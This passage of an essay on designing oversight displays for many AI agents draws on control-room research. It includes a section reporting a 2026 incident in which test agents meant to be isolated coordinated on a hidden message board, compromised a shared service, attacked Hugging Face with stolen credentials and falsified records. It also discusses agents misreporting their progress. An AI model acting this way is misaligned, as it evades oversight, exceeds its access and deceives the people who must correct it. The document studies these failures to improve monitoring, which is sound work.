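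Both groups had eight screens, so the amount of screen space doesn't explain the results. Each screen in the traditional interface showed one window at a time. With the ASM interface, the four upper screens always showed the current alarms, trends in the main readings and the status of the operator's whole area. The lower screens showed parts of the plant in increasing detail. When an operator selected a valve or a reading, its details and recent trend appeared beside the diagram. The designers reserved colour for abnormal conditions.

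| | Traditional interface | ASM interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble found before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |
| Scenarios handled successfully | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Each operator worked through nine scenarios, but the published times cover only four of them. At four scenarios per operator, the percentages for early detection correspond to 4 of 40 attempts with the traditional interface and 21 of 44 with the ASM interface.

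Both groups had alarms, so the trial tested a better display as an addition to alarms, not as a replacement for them. Operators with the ASM interface still failed to find the trouble before the alarm in slightly more than half of the attempts, so an overseer would still need alerts even with an excellent display.

The difference is large, but the constant overview may not account for all of it. The ASM interface also changed the colours, the trend graphs and how operators moved between screens. Two of its upper screens could run event-detection software, which may have found some of the problems. The operators came from different plants and were not randomly assigned to an interface, though the researchers tested their knowledge of the plant and recorded their experience, and Chemical Processing describes the groups as equally skilled. The consortium and NOVA, which had both invested in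 the design, paid for the trial.

Errington and colleagues report a statistical test for the time operators took but none for early detection. They give the result for time as F(1, 19) = 11.689, p < .001, but that F corresponds to a p of about .003. The difference in time is still unlikely to be due to chance. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) was still printing the 10% and 48% figures two decades later.

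The trial supports keeping the state and recent trends of the whole job in view while the overseer works on one part of it. Copying the structure of the software is a poor way to decide what that view should contain. Bullemer, Reising and Jones (2009), in *Operator Interface Requirements*, criticise designers who copy a plant's engineering drawings onto the operators' screens. One display they had seen showed only a pump, because the drawing was laid out that way. Displays copied from drawings can leave out relations that operators need, such as whether the material going into a process balances what comes out. A screen with one panel for each agent has the same fault if no panel shows whether the payments add up.

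### In view but unnoticed

People can miss most of what happens on a display that is always visible. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 18 professional operators matched pictures of flags while an overview beside them played recordings of a plant in trouble. The matching task stood in for operators' usual other work. They also had to call out each reading on the overview that changed state, for example from normal to abnormal or from abnormal to alarm.

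The operators called out 11.9% of the changes when they used a schematic overview, which puts numbers on a diagram of the plant's equipment. They called out 28.8% when they used a functional overview, whose gauges showed each reading against its normal range and alarm limits. They matched the same number of flags with both displays, so they didn't detect more changes by neglecting the flag-matching task.

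Some of the missed changes were readings returning to normal, which needed no action, and operators may have noticed others without mentioning them. The recordings also stopped twice so operators could say whether particular readings were normal, abnormal or in alarm. They answered 62.8% correctly with the functional display and 56.4% with the schematic one, compared with about a third expected from guessing. So the operators took in more than they called out, but a designer still can't assume that a busy overseer has seen something because it was on the screen.

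The functional display helped less in the more complex scenarios. Tharanathan and colleagues suggest that its shapes may overwhelm viewers when many readings change together. That would be a serious weakness in a display for agents, because a shared cause such as a failing database can change every agent's readings at once.

One solution is to show very little while things are normal. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1*, tested three overview designs on 48 experienced operators, who also had a second task. They detected deviations most accurately with Calm Water, which shows a tag only when a reading becomes abnormal. The tag's distance from the centre shows how far the reading has moved. Another design, Visual Thesaurus, used a different shape for each kind of gauge. Operators responded most slowly with it and reported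 the highest workload, though it helped them understand the plant's state in some ways.

Calm Water is much like a silent alert, because somebody must define "normal" before a tag can appear. It would work well for the number of connections to the old database, which has a known limit. But the display would stay blank during the yen mistake unless somebody had set a rule for comparing yen totals, whereas the two yen bars are always in view. A designer can therefore hide well-understood readings while they are normal and save the permanent space for relations that have no reliable threshold. Vargas gave every operator an overview, so the results can guide the design of an overview but can't show whether having one helps.

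*Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) found no significant benefit from an overview display. In two studies, 25 licensed nuclear operators answered questions about a simulated plant, such as whether a safety signal had been reset, using an overview, their workstation screens, or both. Accuracy averaged 90% in one study and 86% in the other, and neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly between these conditions.

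However, the researchers had already put the necessary screens in front of the operators and told them not to touch the controls. The operators therefore didn't have to find the right screen, which is the main work an overview should save them. Fernandes and colleagues cite a hypothesis that overviews help simply by making that search unnecessary, and their result fits it. Every operator also received a specific question, so the studies tested how well people read a display when they know what to look for, but an overview should be better for anticipating trouble when they don't know.

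Fernandes and colleagues conclude that an overview should use the same design as the workstations. Operators answered in about 9 seconds on average in a study where the overview matched their workstation screens, and in about 15 seconds in a study where it used different colours and was split into tiles. Consistent colours are sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for them. The slower study included operators from a different type of reactor, who took about 10 seconds longer per question than the others, or twice as long. The others must therefore have taken about 10 seconds, close to the average in the faster study, so unfamiliarity with the plant could explain nearly all of the difference between the studies.

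### Taking the flight strips away

*How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) reports a direct test of replacing a continuous display with queries. Twenty air traffic controllers at the Atlanta centre handled two 25-minute periods of simulated traffic, one with paper strips and one with only a notepad. Without strips, they could still call up flight plans on a small screen, one aircraft at a time.

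| | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plans called up | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Actions left to do at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The number of actions left at the end did not differ significantly, and neither did an expert's ratings of the controllers' performance or the controllers' ratings of their own workload. The controllers compensated by asking the computer for information, and they had almost five more minutes to watch the radar because they no longer had strips to read and mark.

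The experiment is good evidence against keeping everything on display. Strips showed the details of every aircraft, including some that hadn't arrived yet, but controllers managed without most of those details most of the time. Several also misjudged how working without strips affected their attention, saying they had less time to watch the radar when they actually had more. Designers who ask overseers what they want on screen should therefore also measure what overseers use.

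Some of the benefit probably came from not having to mark the strips, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of losing the information on them. More importantly, the controllers still had radar continuously showing where every aircraft was, and the computer still warned them when it projected that two aircraft would come too close. The experiment is therefore evidence for moving supporting details into a query tool, but not for overseeing agents with queries alone.

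The lack of a significant difference in performance is also only limited reassurance, because twenty people working for 25 minutes might not reveal a small but dangerous effect, and the expert could rate each part of the job only as "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory". Nobody asked the controllers to predict what would happen next. Two said they couldn't plan ahead without strips, and four said strips were especially useful for planning.

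Albright and colleagues think controllers responded to pilots more slowly because calling up a flight plan took longer than glancing at a strip. An extra eleven seconds matters little to a pilot who wants a smoother altitude, but it would matter a great deal to an overseer trying to stop an agent in the middle of a deletion.

Experiments by Waldron and colleagues (2007) suggest that people remember more and plan more when information takes more time and effort to see (a higher "information access cost"). If looking takes no effort, a person can keep glancing back and has little reason to remember anything.

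This is an argument against making every fact about the agents available at a glance, but it applies best to facts that stay the same. An overseer who has learned that the old database accepts 200 connections can use that number all weekend, but if she memorises how many connections are in use, that number may be wrong a minute later. Hiding facts also works badly for someone who returns to an agent after a long interruption, like the developer in the invented hour who had forgotten her instructions to the test-writing agent. She needed to see them again quickly, even if working harder to find them earlier might have helped her learn them.

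### Reading what an agent did

The closest evidence on AI agents concerns people who review a record of an agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface lists the plan and each action, summarises groups of actions, and keeps screenshots.

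In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could also watch the browser live. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was estimating the price for a child when the agent couldn't find it. This happened six times, and only three of the people affected noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

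The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the system interrupted them with a prompt and the other because they happened to be watching the live view at the right moment. For almost everyone else, the assumption stayed in a long record that they had no particular reason to search. Participants found that record wordy and repetitive, and one said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back."

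The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, reviewers recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification. Each version was tested on its own tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

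Reviewers often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. That explains how a flowchart could mislead them, since an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price. Overseers of the payments job would have the same difficulty with a record that listed "read, convert, write, check" for every batch.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full record, so that a reviewer could click a requirement to see the evidence for it. They compared this interface with the original. Each person judged four answers with each interface, and two of the four were wrong.

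| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when a reviewer caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when a reviewer accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. Reviewers seem to have found errors faster with the new interface, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that effect includes no difference. They were also more confident in wrong answers, though the interval for that effect only just excludes no difference.

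The check marks are a plausible cause of the misplaced confidence. If the agent's record wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the interface showed reviewers a green check mark beside that requirement. This is another reason to take a display's readings from sources that the agents don't write to. Where no such source exists, the display could list the agent's assumption without marking it as correct. Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

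The three studies show that a well-organised record can make looking things up faster without making people better at finding mistakes. They don't show how people would do with a continuous display, because most of the reviewing took place after the agent had finished. Participants in the third study could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface.

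### Matching the arrangement to the warning interval

None of these studies compares continuous displays, alerts and queries for people overseeing AI agents. Anthropic's testers only answered approval requests, and Long and colleagues tested their dashboard together with other tools. Until someone compares the three, timing is the best basis for choosing among them.

Suppose an overseer needs ten seconds to look at each agent on the display and understand what she sees. With twelve agents, a full scan takes two minutes. Even if she does nothing but scan, trouble that begins just after she looks at an agent can go unseen for two minutes. She then needs more time to work out what is wrong and stop it.

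The warning interval has to cover both periods:

warning interval > time between looks at the same agent + time to understand and act

In practice she has other work to do, so the time between looks will be much longer than two minutes. The table assumes that she needs three minutes to understand a problem and act.

| She starts a scan every | Share of her time spent scanning | Shortest warning interval the display can cover |
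|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100% | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 13% | 18 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 33 minutes |

Scanning every 15 minutes is probably a reasonable burden for someone with other work. The disk problem in the invented hour had a warning interval of 32 minutes, so scanning every 30 minutes would be slightly too slow if the overseer had just looked away when the first sign appeared.

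These figures assume that she notices the trouble the first time she looks, which the experiment with refinery operators makes doubtful. If she has a 50% chance of noticing it at each look, her chance of noticing it within four looks is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). With a scan every 15 minutes, the fourth look could come an hour after the first sign, so the display would need a warning interval of about 63 minutes. This calculation assumes that the looks are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, a growing gap between two lines will become easier to see, but an overseer who has misunderstood a reading once may misunderstand it every time.

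For an overseer who scans the display every 15 minutes and needs three minutes to act, the rule gives three ranges, based on how soon harm can follow the first sign of trouble. If it can follow in less than three minutes, she can't act in time, so software has to block the action or make the agent wait. If it takes between three and 18 minutes, she has time to act but may not look soon enough, so she needs an alert. If it takes more than 18 minutes, the display is enough, although even more time would give her more chances to notice the sign.

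Here is how the rule might apply to the payments job. The third row assumes that customer traffic rises over about ten minutes.

| What could go wrong | Time from first sign to harm | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes payments | Less than a second | Permissions that prevent it |
| An agent suddenly doubles its connections | Seconds | An automatic limit |
| Customers arrive early on Saturday and use up the spare connections | About 10 minutes | An alert |
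| An agent spends its budget too fast | 15 hours | The display, with an alarm on the projected total |
| Yen amounts arrive a hundred times too small | Many hours, until the company loses the old database | The display |

If the screen is full, the budget can be left to its alarm, which frees permanent space for relations such as the yen totals.

The designer can leave information to a query tool if the overseer will need it only once she has a question, and if a delay of some seconds won't matter. For example, she can look up why an agent set aside a particular payment. The number of payments set aside should stay on the display, since a sudden rise would prompt her to ask. The answer should open beside the display, not on top of it, as on the ASM interface's main workstations, where extra windows never covered critical information about the plant.

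Some problems develop too fast for a person to stop and are too unusual for anyone to have written a rule to block them. Rearranging the screens won't help with these, but a designer can often lengthen the warning interval. For example, the company could move every file an agent deletes into a holding area for 24 hours. A mistaken deletion would then do no permanent harm until the next day, and the display could list the files waiting there. One drawback is that held files still take up space. In the invented hour, the backups deleted at 9:42 would have survived, but if they were held on the same disk, the copying job would still have run out of room two minutes later.

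## Summarising many agents without hiding what matters

An overseer who spends ten seconds on each agent can scan twelve agents in two minutes, but a thousand would take her almost three hours. A display for that many agents has to summarise their work, and any summary leaves something out.

### A thousand agents and one reader

Coding agents can write much faster than people read. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers had run with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the median step, Claude Code produced 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 5.3 tokens a second.

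At 40 tokens a second each, a thousand agents write 40,000 tokens a second, about 7,500 times what one person can read.

That assumes the agents write without pause. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agents spent only about 41% of their working time generating text and most of the rest waiting for commands to run. Dividing the tokens they produced (186.9 million) by the time they spent on requests (2,783 hours) gives about 19 tokens a second, which brings the ratio closer to 3,500:1. The same correction lowers the ratio for the three agents in the invented hour from about 20:1 to about 11:1.

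Even the lower figure is rough. It includes reasoning that developers can't see, which made up about 41% of Codex's tokens. But it leaves out the files and command output that agents read, and code probably takes longer to read than prose. No plausible correction would make it practical to display everything. At 3,500 to 1, an overseer who read without stopping could give each agent 3.6 seconds an hour, enough to read about 14 of the roughly 50,000 words it had written.

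People feel overloaded long before they have a thousand agents. *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (Kitano, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week deployment of three research agents. According to Long and colleagues, Kitano and colleagues reported "overwhelming information" that users could not manage, so they sorted the agents' records into categories. Categories make a record easier to find, but each category still grows with every agent, so sorting alone won't be enough for a large group.

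### Messages between isolated agents

An overseer who could read everything, but read one agent at a time, would still miss some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

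The dates below come from METR and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What was there to see |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using a shared internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out. Responders found that it had been compromised and took it offline. |
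| July 8 | A day after testing resumed, agents started a new board. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. |
| July 11 | Messages peaked, and about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the attack. |

More than two days passed between the first message on the July 8 board and the height of the attack, which is a long warning even for someone who checks a display only a few times a day. But OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the messages meant.

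A row of status marks, one for each agent, would not have revealed the problem, because each mark would have shown an agent busy with its own test, and the sign of trouble was a connection between agents. Drawing every possible connection is impractical, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. But agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange nothing, so the display needs only the number of agents that have read something another agent wrote. Any value above zero is a warning.

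That number is easy to propose in hindsight, but somebody at OpenAI had a reason to start counting after June 27. Seeing the messages was also not enough, because on-call staff knew about the earlier board and still let the test run.

The incident doesn't show that a display would have worked better than alerts, either. OpenAI offers its customers a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions one at a time, but these tests ran without it. OpenAI later tried this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Some of those actions date from July 8 and 9, so the reviewer might have raised the alarm as early as any display.

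### What each way of condensing hides

Suppose a designer divides a thousand agents by goal into 20 groups of 50 and shows the average spending of each group. If one agent spends ten times as much as the others, its group's average rises by only 18%, which could pass for ordinary variation. Showing the highest spender beside the average makes that agent visible and adds only one figure per group.

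A less obvious weakness of grouping by goal is that it separates agents with different goals even when they use the same services. The agents on the July message board had many different tasks, so grouping by goal would have scattered them. Grouping them by the services they used would have brought them together. But grouping by service could hide contradictory decisions about the same feature by two agents that use separate servers.

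A display should let overseers regroup the agents themselves, because the most useful grouping is sometimes one that nobody chose in advance. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks in its test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An overseer who could group agents by whether any model had ever solved their task would have had a much shorter list to watch. She would also have had reason to expect trouble from the agents on it, since an agent with an impossible task has a motive to look for a way around it.

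The designer could instead show only departures from the plan. This keeps the screen uncluttered, but it hides mistakes that the plan allows, such as the yen mistake in the payments job. If the display compares each agent with the others, it also hides faults they all share, such as a failing database that slows all twelve equally. The overall speed and the money totals need to stay in view even when every agent is on plan.

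Another method is to pick a few runs at random and read them in full. This can turn up problems that nobody thought to count, but it misses rare ones. If 5 runs in 1,000 contain a problem and the overseer reads 20, her chance of seeing at least one of them is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). If 70 runs contain it, her chance is about 76%. A conflict between two particular agents is much harder to find this way, because she would have to pick both agents' runs, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,600.

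Random samples can still reveal a pattern between agents if it is widespread. When METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs, it found that 9 agents had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent.

Reading whole runs is practical only when they are short. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' data took an agent 4.3 minutes, and its output would take a person about 15 minutes to read. But many of the runs in the July incident were millions of tokens long, and each million would take a person about 52 hours of continuous reading. An overseer can sample passages from runs this long, but she may miss a problem that builds up slowly.

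METR had to depend heavily on summaries written by another model, and says it could not otherwise have done the investigation in the time available. Its analysis agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

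More worryingly, the model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was summarising. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first may have *overstated* the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

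So a summary written by a model can hide misconduct that the agent has explained away, and asking the same model again is a poor check. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. Each statement in a summary should link to the record behind it, and the overseer should regularly compare a few summaries with the full runs. Summaries can then suggest where to look, while the totals, groups and random samples give her a chance of noticing what the summaries left out.

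### Showing effects instead of activity

All of these methods condense what the agents do. A designer can also show what has changed in the project the agents are working on. The size of that display depends on the project, so adding agents doesn't make it larger.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph for developers working with one coding agent. The graph divides a program into about eight modules by function, with arrows showing how they work together. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files. If the agent changes a module, it stays highlighted until the developer's next request.

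Chou and colleagues had sixteen developers use the agent to extend a text-formatting program in three 15-minute tasks, each building on the one before. Eight developers, chosen at random, had the graph and a chat window, and the other eight had only the chat window. All sixteen completed all three tasks.

| | With the graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Median score for understanding the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
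| Group's points for explaining how parts relate | 37 | 27 |
| Group's points for locating exact code | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The developers with the graph understood different things about the program, though not noticeably more overall. They could still consult the graph during the test, so they may have read some of the relations off the screen. That matters little for an overseer, who would also have the display in front of her. To anticipate trouble, she probably needs to know what a change might affect more than which line it is on, since she can search for the line.

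The difference in pace is the most striking result, but it needs repeating because Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison, looked at many measures, and had only eight people in each group. They also planted no faults and didn't ask anyone to predict what would go wrong, so the study can't show whether the graph helps people anticipate problems.

Developers didn't always follow up on what the graph showed. They looked into an affected module before making their next request after only nine of the 19 updates that marked changed modules. All eight developers admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The graph showed where the agent had made a change but not why, and developers still wanted to see the code and run tests.

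With a thousand agents, all eight modules would blink constantly. The display would be more useful if it highlighted only unusual effects, such as two agents changing one module or a change to a module not named in any current task.

The graph can also hide things. The limit of eight modules compresses a large program much more than a small one, so a risky change to the refund code might appear only as activity in "Payments". A language model draws the graph and assigns each file to a module, and it could put a file in the wrong one. The graph also covers only the program, so it would not have shown the July messages, which were never part of any codebase.

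### Why agents' own reports are not enough

The simplest way to fill any of these displays is to have each agent report its progress in a sentence. But an agent can mislead an overseer just by leaving something out.

An agent in the payments job might fail to open a file of old payments, convert everything else and report that it had finished. The report would give an overseer no reason to ask questions, but the counts from the two databases would show that some payments had not arrived.

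An agent can also falsify its record. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained successful falsifications. All of those it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out larger ones that it missed. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

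Moving the recording outside the agent helps. Long and colleagues' dashboard uses a separate program that checks each agent's session every two seconds, so an agent doesn't have to stop and write a progress report. But the program can still copy a false statement from the session, so the display needs to take the number of payments moved from a count in the new database.

Long and colleagues also distinguish between an agent reporting that it has finished and the developer accepting the work. The dashboard prompts the developer to verify the result before the task moves to "Done".

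A record is independent only while the agents can't change it. By July 5, agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service at OpenAI, so they could have altered any record kept there. The agents' credentials should not let them write to where the display's data are stored.

Independent records can also be incomplete. To estimate how much the agents' transcripts missed, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The overseer of the payments job could do the same with 100 payments from the new database, looking for each in the agents' logs. If ten were absent, she would know that the logs were missing roughly a tenth of the work.

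### Marking missing, stale and self-reported data

Even a well-designed display will sometimes have old, missing or unconfirmed figures. If these look the same as fresh measurements, the overseer can't tell how far to trust them. The marks below are a proposal, and designers should test whether overseers read them correctly.

| Kind of reading | How it appears | Mistake to prevent |
|---|---|---|
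| Recent measurement | Solid bar with the time of measurement | |
| Stale measurement | Faded bar with its age, such as "12 minutes old" | Taking an old figure for the current one |
| Missing measurement | Empty outline with "no data since 14:05" | Taking a gap for zero, or for good news |
| Agent's own report | Striped bar labelled "agent reports", beside the measured figure if there is one | Taking a claim for a measurement |
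| Model's summary | Text with links to the records, apart from the measurements | Taking an interpretation for a fact |

How quickly a reading becomes stale depends on what it measures:

oldest useful reading = smallest difference that matters / rate of change

At full speed, the agents in the payments job move 5,000 records a minute. The overseer needs counts taken less than 36 seconds apart to notice that 3,000 are missing (3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6 minutes). An agent's spending changes much more slowly. At $8 an hour, a half-hour-old figure is wrong by only $4.

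Stale data are most harmful when a display uses them in a calculation. If the count from the new database stopped updating for 12 minutes while the count from the queue stayed current, the display would show 60,000 payments as missing even though all of them were safe. The display should suspend the calculation and show which count is late, because after a few false alarms this large, the overseer would learn to ignore a real loss.

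Silence is harder to interpret, because an agent that has written nothing for five minutes may just be waiting for a long test. In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 4% of the commands and other tools that agents ran took longer than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of the total running time. The recording program should therefore send its own signal every few seconds. While the signal continues, the display can show the agent as quiet, but if it stops, the display is no longer receiving information about the agent and should show an empty outline.

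Missing data can also make a group look healthier than it is. If 10 agents out of 50 crash and stop reporting, the average speed of the other 40 may look normal. For each group, the display should show how many agents are reporting, such as "40 of 50", and the age of the oldest reading.

Agents' own reports need the clearest mark, because they often look like good news. An agent's claim to have finished should never get the same mark as work someone has checked. In the payments job, the display could show "agents report 7,600,000 moved" next to "database holds 7,400,000". The overseer could then ask about the other 200,000 while the old database was still available.

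## Sharing one picture among several overseers

The payments job runs for 46 hours, so no one person can oversee all of it. Suppose the company puts three overseers on duty at a time. If one of them works out at 3:00 on Saturday why agent 7 costs so much, her colleagues need that explanation too, including those who are off duty. Research on distributed cognition examines how a team and its tools keep and pass on such knowledge.

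### How a cockpit remembers a speed

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows the speed figures that two pilots use to land an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. An airliner can fly slowly only if the crew first extends the slats and flaps on its wings. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

One example is the lowest safe speed with the slats and flaps still in. The fuel panel shows the aircraft's weight as 121,600 pounds. While the crew has little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet and finds the speed, 227 knots. That pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speed aloud, and the flying pilot repeats it. Each then slides a marker to 227 on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Ten to fifteen minutes later, as the aircraft slows and the needle nears the marker, the flying pilot calls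 for the slats and the other pilot moves the lever.

| Where the speed is | Its part in the remembering |
|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | Keeps the speeds for every weight, for the aircraft's whole working life |
| Open card | Keeps the crew's choice of weight, with the speeds that go with it |
| Spoken figure | Carries the speed to the other pilot, who repeats it as a check |
| Markers on both dials | Keep the speed for this one landing, beside the needle |
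| Pilots' own memories | Keep the meaning of each marker, and perhaps the figure as well |

Once the markers are in place, nobody has to recall the number 227. The flying pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a marker and know what that marker means. Hutchins objects to calling the markers memory aids because they don't improve the pilots' memories. Remembering is now shared across the whole cockpit, and the pilots' part of it is easier.

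An overseer of the payments job could use a marker in the same way. At 9:00 on Saturday, customers will need 120 of the old database's 200 connections, which leaves 80 for the agents. On Friday evening, she could mark 80 on the gauge that shows the agents' connections and label the mark "from 9:00, customers need 120". On Saturday morning, a colleague could see that the agents' bar, at 120, is past the mark, without repeating the calculation or knowing who did it.

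The cockpit also shows where cross-checking can fail. Before landing, the pilots compare the two dials with each other and with the card. This would catch a marker set at 272 instead of 227, and Hutchins thinks swapping digits is probably the most common mistake. But if the crew opened the wrong card, both dials would match it and all three would be wrong. To catch that error, a pilot has to compare the weight printed on the card with the fuel panel a few inches above it.

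Hutchins observed more than 100 airline flights and never saw a crew forget to set the speeds. But his description, which he calls "somewhat stylized", comes from an airline's manual. It explains how the arrangement works but doesn't measure how many errors the markers prevent. A later reply, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, agrees that studying the whole cockpit improved on studying single pilots, but argues that Hutchins's description of the cockpit is still incomplete.

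### Watching, pointing and leaving traces

Pilots follow a set procedure, but control-room teams also share a lot of information that no procedure covers. Mackay made detailed notes on over 100 hours of air traffic control near Paris, about half of it on video. One controller plans the incoming traffic while another talks to the pilots, and the planner can see which flight strips the other is touching and when he measures a distance on the radar. She uses this to decide how to pass on a problem. If a new strip doesn't matter yet, she keeps it out of his sight. If he will need it soon, she moves it to the edge of his view. If it is urgent, she puts it on top of the strips he is using. He can still leave it there until he can deal with it.

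The strips also show what the team hasn't finished. Controllers push a strip sideways in its column to mark a conflict or a reminder. When they split the traffic between two positions, everyone treats the person who picks up a strip as responsible for that aircraft. In Bordeaux, where the strips are yellow, controllers talk of the board "getting yellow" as traffic builds.

Mackay saw these habits directly, but she inferred that they make flying safer. She writes that the safety benefits are hard to quantify and that she probably missed some. Sociologists, including Hughes and colleagues, had already argued that nobody can understand the strips apart from the work around them, which is also a reason to be cautious about copying them. The Paris controllers belonged to stable teams that managed themselves, whereas Dutch controllers worked with different colleagues at different times. Strips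 can also get lost. One busy student put a strip in his pocket and then couldn't think where it was, but the radar still showed the aircraft.

### Overhearing

Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, recorded work in the control room of London Underground's Bakerloo Line. A controller manages the gaps between trains, and an assistant beside him makes announcements to passengers. They share a display of train positions and a set of platform cameras. Each overhears the other's calls and acts on them without waiting for an explanation. When the controller changes the timetable, he mutters the new numbers as he works them out, so the assistant knows what is coming. In one incident, the controller stayed on the phone while a crisis developed on the Bakerloo Line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor to alert him.

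To understand a colleague's glance or muttered number, people needed the shared displays and also had to know what had already gone wrong that day. Heath and Luff also warn that giving everyone a separate display would make such glances harder to read. That is a sensible inference from what they saw, but they didn't test it by removing the shared display.

American railway dispatchers use overheard talk to look ahead. Roth, Malsch and colleagues observed and interviewed dispatchers at two centres for *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*. At one centre, seven dispatchers sat in a single room, each responsible for a different stretch of railway, with an overview of the whole network projected on the wall. The dispatchers also listened to other people's radio conversations. When a conductor tells the driver "OK out of New London", a dispatcher can compare the time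 with the schedule and work out how late the train will reach her stretch. If a driver is discussing a faulty engine with the mechanics, she knows early that the train will need another engine.

Overhearing also let a dispatcher catch a dangerous mistake. The dispatcher heard the man in charge of a track crew tell them it was "OK to come out of the lot at Endels". Endels was on the far side of a live track, and the crew had asked for protection on a different track. The dispatcher immediately set the signals to stop oncoming trains and called the man in charge. An alarm could not have caught the mistake because every signal was working correctly.

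The radio channel was overloaded, so railways were considering digital messages. A channel used for data can carry about 20 times as much information as one used for voice. But such messages often go only to the person addressed, so no one else can overhear them. Roth and colleagues point out that designers could broadcast them instead. Space shuttle mission control had a more orderly version of the open radio. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) describes how staff in different places could listen to several audio channels at once without interrupting their own work or anyone else's. The channels followed the structure of the organisation, which helped people know where to listen.

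Overseers of coding agents usually type their instructions in private windows, so a colleague at the next desk doesn't see them. The shared display could include a feed of these instructions. If three overseers each give ten instructions an hour, the feed would have 30 lines an hour to skim, a tiny fraction of what the agents write. A colleague who reads "Ben to agent 7: switch to the cheaper model" could predict that agent 7 will soon make more conversion mistakes.

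### Experiments on group displays

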